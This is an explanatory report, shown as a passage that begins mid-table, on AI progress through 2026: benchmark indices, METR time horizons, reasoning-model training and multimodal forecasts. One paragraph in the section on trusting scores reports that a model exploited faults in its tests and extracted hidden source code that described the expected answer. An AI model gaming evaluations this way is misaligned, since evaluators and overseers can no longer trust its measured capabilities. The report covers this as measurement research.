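| o3 | 20 December | No | 87.7% | 71.7% | 75.7% to 87.5% | about 25% |

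The companies reported the GPQA and SWE-bench results themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation tested models, including o3, on its own ARC-AGI puzzles. Epoch AI tested the released models on FrontierMath, but o3's score came from OpenAI.

The accuracy of a forecast for the end of 2024 could depend on whether the results included o3, which had not yet been released. The best released model scored 12 points lower than o3 on GPQA Diamond, more than 20 points lower on FrontierMath and at least 43 points lower on ARC-AGI. Metaculus counted o3 when it resolved its GPQA question at 87.7%.

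The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also weaker than the one it had shown in December, and used less computing power per answer. It scored 53% on ARC-AGI at its medium setting, and about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it. The December scores showed what OpenAI could do with a large budget, which is a fair thing to forecast, but customers could not buy the version that achieved them.

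### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because the ones that were hard in 2023 were nearly saturated by 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by putting the results of many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which treats each score as the outcome of a contest between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

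predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%.
- a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, and a newer model scores 50% on the hard test but hasn't taken the easy one. The older model's scores show how much harder the second test is, so the newer model would probably score well above 90% on the easy test.

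The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values fix the rest of the scale. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.15, a model at 126 would score 11%, a model at 140 would score 50%, and a model at 154 would score 89%.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
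| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | No | 134.3 | 129.9 to 138.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus took first place by 0.3 points, far less than the margin of error. The next-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

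The highest score among released models then rose by about 16 points by the end of the year. The UK government had estimated a roughly 30% chance that progress would slow before 2025, but progress on this index sped up.

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. On the invented benchmark above, a model that starts at 11% would reach 23% after a year at the slower pace and 50% at the faster one. The reasoning line also starts 4.6 points above the other, so the first reasoning models brought an immediate gain equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

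The contrast between 6 and 14 probably overstates the change, though, because GPT-4 was unusually good for its time, and a line that starts at a high point is flatter. Models without reasoning gained 11 points from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, a period of almost exactly a year, although this gain looks larger because Claude 3 Opus is below the fitted line. Progress had therefore picked up in the spring and summer of 2024, before any reasoning model came out, as other companies caught up with OpenAI and then passed it.

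### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a unit that is easier to grasp. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

1. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
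2. It runs the model on each task, usually six times, with software that lets it use tools.
3. It fits a curve to the results, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the horizon.

If β were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80% of half-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon averages about 50% success on two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

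The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR replaced some of its tasks and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both the old and new sets of tasks.

| Period | Old tasks (170) | New tasks (228) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old results for the earliest models |
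| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days means growing about 3.6-fold a year, and doubling every 89 days means growing about 17-fold. Progress since 2024 has been faster than the long-run average on both sets of tasks.

It is harder to say when the speed-up began, because most of it appears in 2025 on the old tasks but in 2024 on the new ones. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 8.5 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 175 days. From then to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it doubled every 115 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives roughly similar doubling times, about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. On the new tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's horizon is only 3.6 minutes, and the doubling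 times for the same two periods are 117 and 113 days.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also gives a reason to discount the gains of 2024. Fithian reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the growth in 2024 was between 3 and 30 minutes.

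Time horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 5 hours and 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that if the human times were off by as much as people normally differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because most such errors shift the horizons of old and new models together. They would not shift together if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

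### The slowdown reports of November 2024

Two months after the first reasoning models appeared, three news organisations reported that progress was slowing. The Information wrote on 9 November that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees thought it was not reliably better at coding. Two days later, Reuters published an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left it that year, said that gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off. On 13 November, Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, that Google's next Gemini was not meeting internal expectations, and that Anthropic's largest Claude 3.5 model was behind schedule.

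Sutskever went further in a talk at the NeurIPS conference on 13 December. He said that pre-training as the field knew it would "unquestionably end", because computing power kept growing while the supply of data did not. He pointed out that there is only one internet and compared its text to a fossil fuel. He expected the field to turn to agents, synthetic data and models that use more computing power on each answer.

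OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so outsiders can check at least part of the reporting on large training runs. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, a real improvement of 8 points over the last GPT-4o of 2024. But it was only 2 points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, and 5 points behind o1, which had come out two months earlier. The reporters seem to have been right that the large runs were disappointing for their cost.

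The top score on the ECI rose faster between February and December 2024 than in any comparable period since, so the many readers who took the headlines to mean that AI as a whole was slowing down were wrong. Sutskever's own argument was narrower, and the third replacement he suggested, using more computing power per answer, was already working. OpenAI announced o3 one week after his talk.

### How reasoning models work

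Developers make a reasoning model by giving an ordinary pre-trained model many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model writes out many attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning, a training method, then adjusts the model's parameters so that the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers become more likely and the rest less likely, without anyone having to write the reasoning by hand. Over many rounds, the model starts to write longer reasoning, check its results and go back when an approach fails.

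This creates two new ways to use computing power. Developers can run more reinforcement learning, and users can let the model write more before it answers. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with more of either.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pre-trained model as DeepSeek-V3, so comparing the two is the cleanest test of how much reasoning training adds. V3 came out in December 2024 and scored 133.1 on the ECI. R1 followed less than four weeks later and scored 139.7. That 6.6-point gain came from further training alone, and it is about as much as models without reasoning had gained in a year.

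Returns to pre-training could therefore fall while total capability rose. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in spending on either kind of training adds 5 points. A company that already spends $100 million on pre-training must spend another $900 million to gain 5 points. If it spends only $100,000 on reinforcement learning, it can get the same gain there for another $900,000. The second option is clearly better, and to outsiders the result would look like a sudden acceleration.

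Reinforcement learning stops yielding cheap gains once spending on it approaches spending on pre-training. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay, uses this argument to predict that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where it is hard to apply.

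### How far to trust the scores

Test questions can leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers will look better than it is. The GPQA questions and the SWE-bench repositories are on the internet, so leakage could have inflated some of the 2024 results. FrontierMath's problems were unpublished, but OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of them. Epoch AI made this clear only after the o3 announcement. OpenAI said it had not trained on the problems.

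The best evidence that measured capability gains are real comes from tests that developers did not run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of UK government evaluations. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. On apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, the success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. At the beginning of 2024, models also beat biologists with PhDs for the first time on a set of open-ended questions that the institute had developed privately. Leaked test questions cannot easily explain gains across so many separate tests, though they may explain a few points on any one of them.

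Companies also choose which results to publish and under what conditions. Performance depends heavily on the software around a model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best such software in late 2024 raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a basic setup, so companies' own figures are only roughly comparable. The drop from o3's December scores to those of the released version shows how large the effect of such differences can be. Epoch AI's trend avoids that problem because it includes only released models, and it dates o3 to April 2025.

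Cheating by newer models has also made measurement harder. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

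o3's results on ARC-AGI raised the question of cost. The lower score, 75.7%, came from 6 attempts per puzzle at about $20 each puzzle. The higher one used 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computing power, which at the same rate comes to over $3,400 per puzzle, for a gain of 12 points. A person would do one for about $5. By that standard the higher score was a demonstration and little more.

Prices fell quickly, however. OpenAI released o3-mini six weeks after o1, at $4.40 per million output tokens against o1's $60. It scored 141.5 on the ECI, about a point below o1. In August 2025, the company released the weights of gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. It scored about the same as o1-mini had eleven months before. High cost is a reasonable objection to a score when it is announced, but it has been a poor guide to what the same capability would cost a year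 later.

Saturation hides progress instead of exaggerating it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its 2026 model, reports 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles of 2024. Neither test can now distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a better model. The ECI can add harder benchmarks, but only if researchers can write them fast enough. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its January 2026 task set has too few tasks that the best models fail.

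The most serious objection is that high scores do not translate into useful work. METR uses self-contained tasks that a program can score, and it compares models with someone new to the job rather than an employee who knows the project. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

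Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in actual use. He converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% reliability and got 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. From data the companies published on their own staff's use of AI, he calculated horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The gap was smaller when he compared the same models on both measures, but the benchmark-based horizons were still 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends implied.

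Part of the gap comes from the 80% standard. If a fifth of the short requests that staff make are too vague or impossible to complete, the 80% horizon is close to zero however capable the model is. Naam's benchmark figure is also converted from another index rather than measured directly. But these two problems can't plausibly explain a factor of 30. Benchmark scores exaggerate how much of a real job a model can do unaided, probably by a lot.

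Benchmark scores are a better guide to the direction of progress than to how much practical work models can do. OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Most forecasts for 2024 concerned benchmark scores, so the gap between scores and practical work does little to change which forecasts were right. It matters more for people who took those forecasts as predictions about jobs or the economy.

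### The same measures in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A single index number now hides differences of several points between subjects.

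The score of 166 matches the faster trend. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, passes 166 in late September. For a while that summer, progress seemed as if it might be falling behind, because no model released in July or the first half of August beat Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, while the line had climbed to over 164. GPT-6 Astra closed this gap. Models also now hold the lead for much less time. The Decoder counts 17 changes at the top since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

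Time horizons are now so long that METR can barely measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gave an update with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 had not appeared by then.

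Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are new, so there are no earlier results from which to calculate a trend. The fast growth since 2024 applies mainly to work that a program can check.

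Within that limit, both series still show the change of pace. The ECI has followed the steeper line for two years, as long as the entire earlier trend, so a lucky run of releases in late 2024 no longer explains it well. METR's horizon is doubling about twice as fast as it did on average from 2019 to 2025. The evidence for when the pace changed is weaker. The ECI shows a jump in September 2024 but also faster progress in the months before it, and METR's figures support either 2024 or 2025, depending on the tasks.

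## Multimodal systems: predictions and outcomes

Most of the benchmarks that show how fast AI has improved use only text. Forecasters also expected models to become multimodal, which can mean any of these claims:

- Models will read images, so that a user can supply a photograph or a chart and get a written answer.
- Models will produce images, sound or video as well as text.
- Developers will train a single network on all these kinds of data from the start, instead of joining parts that they trained separately.

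It is often hard to tell from a product whether a single model handles several modalities or separate models work together. In late 2023, for example, ChatGPT could generate images, but GPT-4 only wrote a description and passed it to DALL-E 3, a separate image generator.

### How an image becomes model input

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, so a developer has to convert images into the same form. The most common design joins an image encoder to a finished language model:

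1. Software resizes the image and cuts it into small squares called patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches if each is 14 pixels wide.
2. The encoder, a network already trained on images and often their captions, turns the patches into lists of numbers that describe what they show.
3. A small added layer converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for its tokens.
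4. The language model reads them together with the user's question and writes an answer.

DeepMind's Flamingo, from April 2022, is the best-known early example. Most of its 80 billion parameters were in the language model Chinchilla, and DeepMind left those unchanged. Flamingo reduced each image to 64 lists of numbers, and DeepMind added layers to Chinchilla that could use them. These layers had no effect at first and gained influence during training, so the language model kept its existing abilities.

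This design saves money because the developer can reuse two expensive networks. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it the dominant approach in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They also point out its weakness, which is that the two networks were trained separately, on different data and for different purposes.

The main alternative is to train one network on a single stream of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes one version. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. A compression network divides it into a grid of 32 by 32 cells and replaces each cell with the number of the closest match in a learned catalogue of 8,192 entries, so the image becomes 1,024 tokens. Speech becomes 50 tokens a second, from a catalogue of 2,000. The model then learns to predict the next token,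 whatever kind of data it belongs to. To produce an image, it predicts 1,024 image tokens, and a decoder turns them back into pixels.

The compression loses a lot of detail. Choosing one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so the tokens hold about 13,000 bits, while the original image has about 1.6 million. Small print and fine lines can easily disappear.

DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, handled text, images, video game controls and robot movements in a single stream, but it could output only text and actions. Chameleon, which Meta described in May 2024, could read and produce images. Google says it trained Gemini on several kinds of data from the start, though it has not published enough detail for outsiders to check how.

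The two designs overlap, because even a single-stream model may depend on a separately trained compressor or encoder. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta and New York University trained one network from scratch to predict words and generate images, but mostly fed it images through a pretrained encoder. When they used raw pixels instead, the generated images were worse, though the model answered questions about images almost as well. Wu and colleagues used no encoder and passed image patches through a single layer. Their model takes images as input but cannot generate them, because it is trained to predict only text.

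### What arrived by the end of 2024

Altman said in 2021 that GPT-4 would handle only text, but the model OpenAI released in March 2023 could also read images. Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says…* that OpenAI at first offered this feature only through Be My Eyes, an app for people with visual impairments. ChatGPT users got it in September, and Google announced Gemini in December.

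GPT-4o followed in May 2024. OpenAI had trained it as one network for text, images and sound. ChatGPT's earlier voice feature had used three models in a row, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. With GPT-4, this took 5.4 seconds on average, and the model that wrote the reply received no information about the speaker's tone of voice. GPT-4o replied in about a third of a second.

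OpenAI usually announced these abilities long before most customers could use them.

| Ability | Announced | Available to paying ChatGPT users | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 reads images | March 2023 | September 2023 | 6 months |
| Sora produces video | February 2024 | December 2024 | 10 months |
| GPT-4o converses in speech | May 2024 | September 2024 | 4 months |
| GPT-4o produces images | May 2024 | March 2025 | 10 months |

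A forecast about the end of 2024 could therefore be right about the technology OpenAI had built but wrong about its products. Sora's clips also got shorter, from up to a minute in the February preview to at most 20 seconds in the December product.

Open-weight models also gained vision in 2024. Meta released Chameleon's weights in June with image generation disabled. In September it released Llama 3.2 Vision, which joins an image encoder to a language model much as Flamingo did. These models were well behind the closed ones. On MMMU Pro, a test described below, the largest Llama 3.2 Vision model scored 48% and GPT-4o scored 64%.

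By the end of 2024, leading models could typically read images, and at least one could converse in speech. Separate systems still generated most images and video. Some single networks were trained on several kinds of data, but they had not replaced the older design.

The number of large multimodal models also rose steeply in Epoch AI's data, which class a model as large-scale if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 used. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, used these data and found that the number released per year had risen by 1,150% in two years. Because BOND's chart goes no higher than 25, this 12.5-fold increase must have been from 2 to 25, probably between 2022 and 2024. For large video models, BOND reports a 120% rise in one year, which by the same reasoning means from 5 to 11.

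These counts exaggerate the shift towards multimodal models. The threshold is fixed, so more models of every kind pass it as computing gets cheaper. Passing it costs only hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026). The same model can also count as both a multimodal and a video model. On the other hand, the database may leave out some models that companies kept secret.

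### How the predictions turned out

Altman made the best-known prediction when he told the investor Reid Hoffman, in the interview *AI for the Next Era*, that he expected multimodal models "in not that much longer". Chartable, a podcast directory, dates the recording to August 2022, and Search Engine Journal dates the podcast to 13 September.

GPT-4 came out about seven months after the recording, so Altman was right, but his prediction took little foresight. Flamingo and Gato already existed, and OpenAI had probably finished or nearly finished GPT-4's main training run, since Kahn reports that the company spent about six months after that fine-tuning the model before its release in March 2023. The uncertain part was whether OpenAI would release the image feature.

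Altman also made a bolder prediction, quoted by Search Engine Journal, that a single model would handle "every modality" and move easily between them. He gave no date. GPT-4o did much of this in 2024, but OpenAI still used a separate model for video. The prediction has not come true for leading models in general either, since Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, produces only text.

*State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022), published on 11 October, made a much more specific forecast, that DeepMind would train a multimodal reinforcement learning model with 10 billion parameters within a year. *AI's Year in Review*, a summary of the report, notes that this would be about ten times the size of Gato, which had 1.2 billion. The State of AI Report graded the forecast as a miss because nobody had disclosed such research.

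That grade looks harsh. In July 2023, Google DeepMind published RT-2, a model that reads images and instructions and outputs robot movements, in versions with 12 billion and 55 billion parameters. RT-2 fails the forecast as worded because it learned from recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. But Gato had also learned from recordings, so a grader judging the forecast by its substance could have called it partly right.

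The graders were more lenient about sound. They had predicted that generative audio tools would attract more than 100,000 developers by September 2023, and counted this as correct because two companies each claimed over a million users, though users are not necessarily developers. In 2023 they predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main US chart or Spotify's list of top hits for 2024. They counted this as correct too, citing a song released before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

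In Stanford HAI's *What to Expect in 2023 in AI* (2022), the computer scientist Percy Liang correctly predicted that video would be a big focus in 2023. He added that by then people might be unable to tell whether a human or a computer had made a video, starting with short ones. The public tools of 2023 made clips of a few seconds in which faces and objects often changed shape, so most viewers could tell that a computer had made them. Some of the Sora clips that OpenAI showed in February 2024 came much closer to passing as human-made. Liang had said only that this "may" happen, so his forecast was about a year early at worst.

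A year later, Anastasis Germanidis, a co-founder of the video company Runway, correctly predicted in The Batch's *Hopes for 2024* that video models would rapidly become better and easier to control. He also expected a "nontrivial percentage" of online video to make some use of them by the end of 2024. Nobody can score this prediction, because he gave no threshold and nobody measures how much online video uses AI. He also had a commercial reason to be optimistic. In the same issue, Sara Hooker of Cohere correctly predicted that models would handle several kinds of input at once and become smaller and faster.

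| Prediction | Made | Deadline | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: multimodal models soon | August 2022 | None | Right, but OpenAI was already building one |
| Altman: every kind of data in one model | August 2022 | None | Partly right by the end of 2024 |
| State of AI Report: a much larger successor to Gato | October 2022 | October 2023 | Graded a miss, but RT-2 came close |
| Liang: generated video may pass as real | December 2022 | End of 2023 | About a year early |
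| Germanidis: rapidly improving video models | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Right |
| Germanidis: a nontrivial share of online video | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Too vague to score |
| Hooker: models that take several kinds of input | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Right |

UK officials, who in 2023 expected models to become increasingly multimodal, were also right, though it would have been hard to be wrong.

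Hardly any of these forecasters gave probabilities. *Rating my AI Predictions* reports the results of one who did. The forecaster gave a 70% chance that ChatGPT or its successor would be able to generate images by the end of 2023, which happened that October, and a 90% chance that OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft would publish nothing that year about adding video to a language model ready for use. The second prediction appears to have been wrong, because Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemini in December covered video. The Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.81, and the larger one came from underestimating progress, as in most of the forecasting contests.

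### How well models understand images

The usual test of multimodal systems is MMMU, whose college-level questions include images. Human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6%, with a middle score of 82.6%. MMMU Pro is a harder version that leaves out questions models could answer without seeing the image. The company Vals AI ran its own tests on a four-option version of MMMU Pro and reported them in *MMMU Pro* (2026).

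| Model | Date | MMMU | MMMU Pro, tested by Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 59.4% | – |
| GPT-4o | Mid-2024 | 69.1% | 64.0% |
| o1 | Late 2024 | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85.4% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Spring 2026 | 86.0% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 90.6% |

The top MMMU score rose by about 19 percentage points in 2024, passing the scores of the weakest human experts but not that of the middle-scoring expert. The highest score on LLM Stats' *MMMU* leaderboard in 2026, 86.0%, is still below the best expert's score.

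Vals AI concludes that the leading models have now slightly passed the best human experts, though the experts took MMMU and the models took MMMU Pro. Every model in the table with both scores scored 1 to 5 points lower on MMMU Pro, so a model that gets 90.6% on it would probably also beat the experts' 88.6% on MMMU. Vals AI has stopped running MMMU Pro on new models because it is saturated. The top ten models are within 2.5 points of each other, and chance alone can move a score by about 1 point.

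Multimodal progress was slower than progress in mathematics. From GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5.1, the odds of a correct answer on MMMU Pro doubled about every ten months, whereas on MATH they doubled more than twice a year. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because unclear or wrongly marked questions hold down scores near the top of the scale.

Prices fell much faster. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 86.0% at $0.50 per million output tokens, while o1 scored 77.4% at $60.

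A few results clearly do not reflect visual ability. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, which is below chance, while the related Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%. The most likely causes are answers that were in the wrong format or cut off by the length limit.

Models that scored high on exams often did poorly on visual tasks that people find easy. BLINK, a benchmark from 2024, consists of questions that people can answer almost at a glance, such as which of two marked points is closer to the camera. People averaged about 96% and GPT-4 with vision 51%, only 13 points better than guessing. Other researchers found in the same year that leading models often could not tell whether two circles overlapped or count how many times two lines crossed. In September 2025, people got 89% right on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, and the best model got 13%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)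 still gave models' understanding of time its own highlight.

One reason for the contrast is that exam questions contain useful information besides the image. The wording and answer options often narrow the choice, and a model that knows the subject can then work out the answer. A question about two overlapping circles has no such clues. According to *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), models trained jointly on several kinds of data often rely too heavily on text. A forecaster who predicted expert-level scores on visual exams would therefore have been right much sooner than one who predicted that models would see as reliably as people.

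### Whether images and sound improve a model's text

Some researchers expected multimodal training to do more than let models see. Tong and colleagues give two common arguments for it. The first is that text is only a "lossy compression of reality", so images and video might teach a model about space and physical cause and effect. The second is that good text is running short, while there is far more video than anyone has used for training. If both arguments hold, multimodal training should also improve a model's reasoning in text.

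Aghajanyan and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure how kinds of data affect each other. They ran more than 250 experiments and extended Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to pairs of data types, such as speech and text:

L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − C + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the loss of one model trained on both kinds of data, averaged over the two.
- L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models of the same size, each trained on one kind.
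- C is the most that the two kinds can help each other, because they share information.
- A/Nᵅ and B/Dᵝ are the costs of competition. They shrink as the number of parameters, N, and the total number of training tokens, D, increase.

If the benefit C is larger than the two competition penalties combined, the joint model does better than the separate ones. For example, using invented numbers, if C is 0.10, a small model with combined penalties of 0.15 would do 0.05 worse by training on both kinds of data, while a large model with combined penalties of 0.06 would do 0.04 better.

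For speech and text, the fitted formula predicted that the break-even point requiring the least compute would be at 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on slightly more data, and it beat the separate models, while smaller ones did not. This was a real forecast, because the largest model used to fit the formula had only 6.7 billion parameters. The break-even point requires about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fortieth of what GPT-3 used, so developers could already have trained such a model in 2020.

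However, the result is for the average loss on speech and text, so the joint model could have beaten the average by being better only at speech. It also comes from a single test of one pair of modalities. Images may be a harder case, since their loss falls more slowly with model size. According to the fitted formulas, making a model ten times larger removes 34% of the loss due to limited size when the data is text, but only 26% when it is images.

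Later experiments suggest that text data helps models generate images more than visual data helps them predict text. Tong and colleagues trained models on 520 billion tokens of text, with or without an equal amount of other data. Adding video left the loss on ordinary web text about the same or slightly lower. Adding images with captions raised it slightly, which they attribute to the captions being unlike normal text. On a second, less familiar set of texts, every mixture did slightly worse than text alone. Adding text to a fixed amount of image data consistently improved the generated images.

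*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same benefit for understanding images. Scores rose on every type of visual test when up to 200 billion tokens of text were added to a fixed 50 billion tokens of image data. But the model with the most text also trained on five times as many tokens in total, so some of the gain may simply come from more training.

Wu and colleagues found that when they added image data equal to 10%, 20% and 30% of the text, a model needed 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more compute to reach the same text loss as one trained on text alone. If the image data had been useless for text, the increases would have been 10%, 20% and 30%, so it helped a little, but not enough to offset the compute used to train on it.

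The small benefit in the first paper probably came from the words that accompanied the images, not from the images themselves. In a second paper, *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers trained pairs of models on identical text, including captions and illustrated documents. One model in each pair also received the images, and the other received blank padding in their place. The text loss was the same to within about 0.13%, and so were average scores on 15 text benchmarks.

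The pictures helped with some spatial problems posed entirely in words. In the largest model, they brought fairly steady gains in keeping track of where things are, finding a route and planning a series of moves. Gains in geometry and everyday physics were less consistent. These results give some support to the idea that models learn about space from images, but not to the hope that images would improve their reasoning in general. The experiments also don't show that video can make up for a shortage of text, since the models trained on video had just as much text as the others.

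This evidence all comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest model in Wu and colleagues' experiments used 3 billion parameters per token and about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o used about 6,500 times as much compute. Tests of ordinary scaling laws support extrapolating by a factor of ten or perhaps a hundred. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula, competition between modalities gives way to mutual benefit as models grow, so larger models might gain more.

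OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4's exam results with and without vision is the closest thing to evidence from a leading model on whether training on images improves reasoning in text. According to the 2023 State of AI Report, vision made little difference on most tasks and a huge difference on a few. These results mainly show which exams have important diagrams. To test this directly, a company would have to train two models of GPT-4's size, one with images and one without, and none has published such a comparison.
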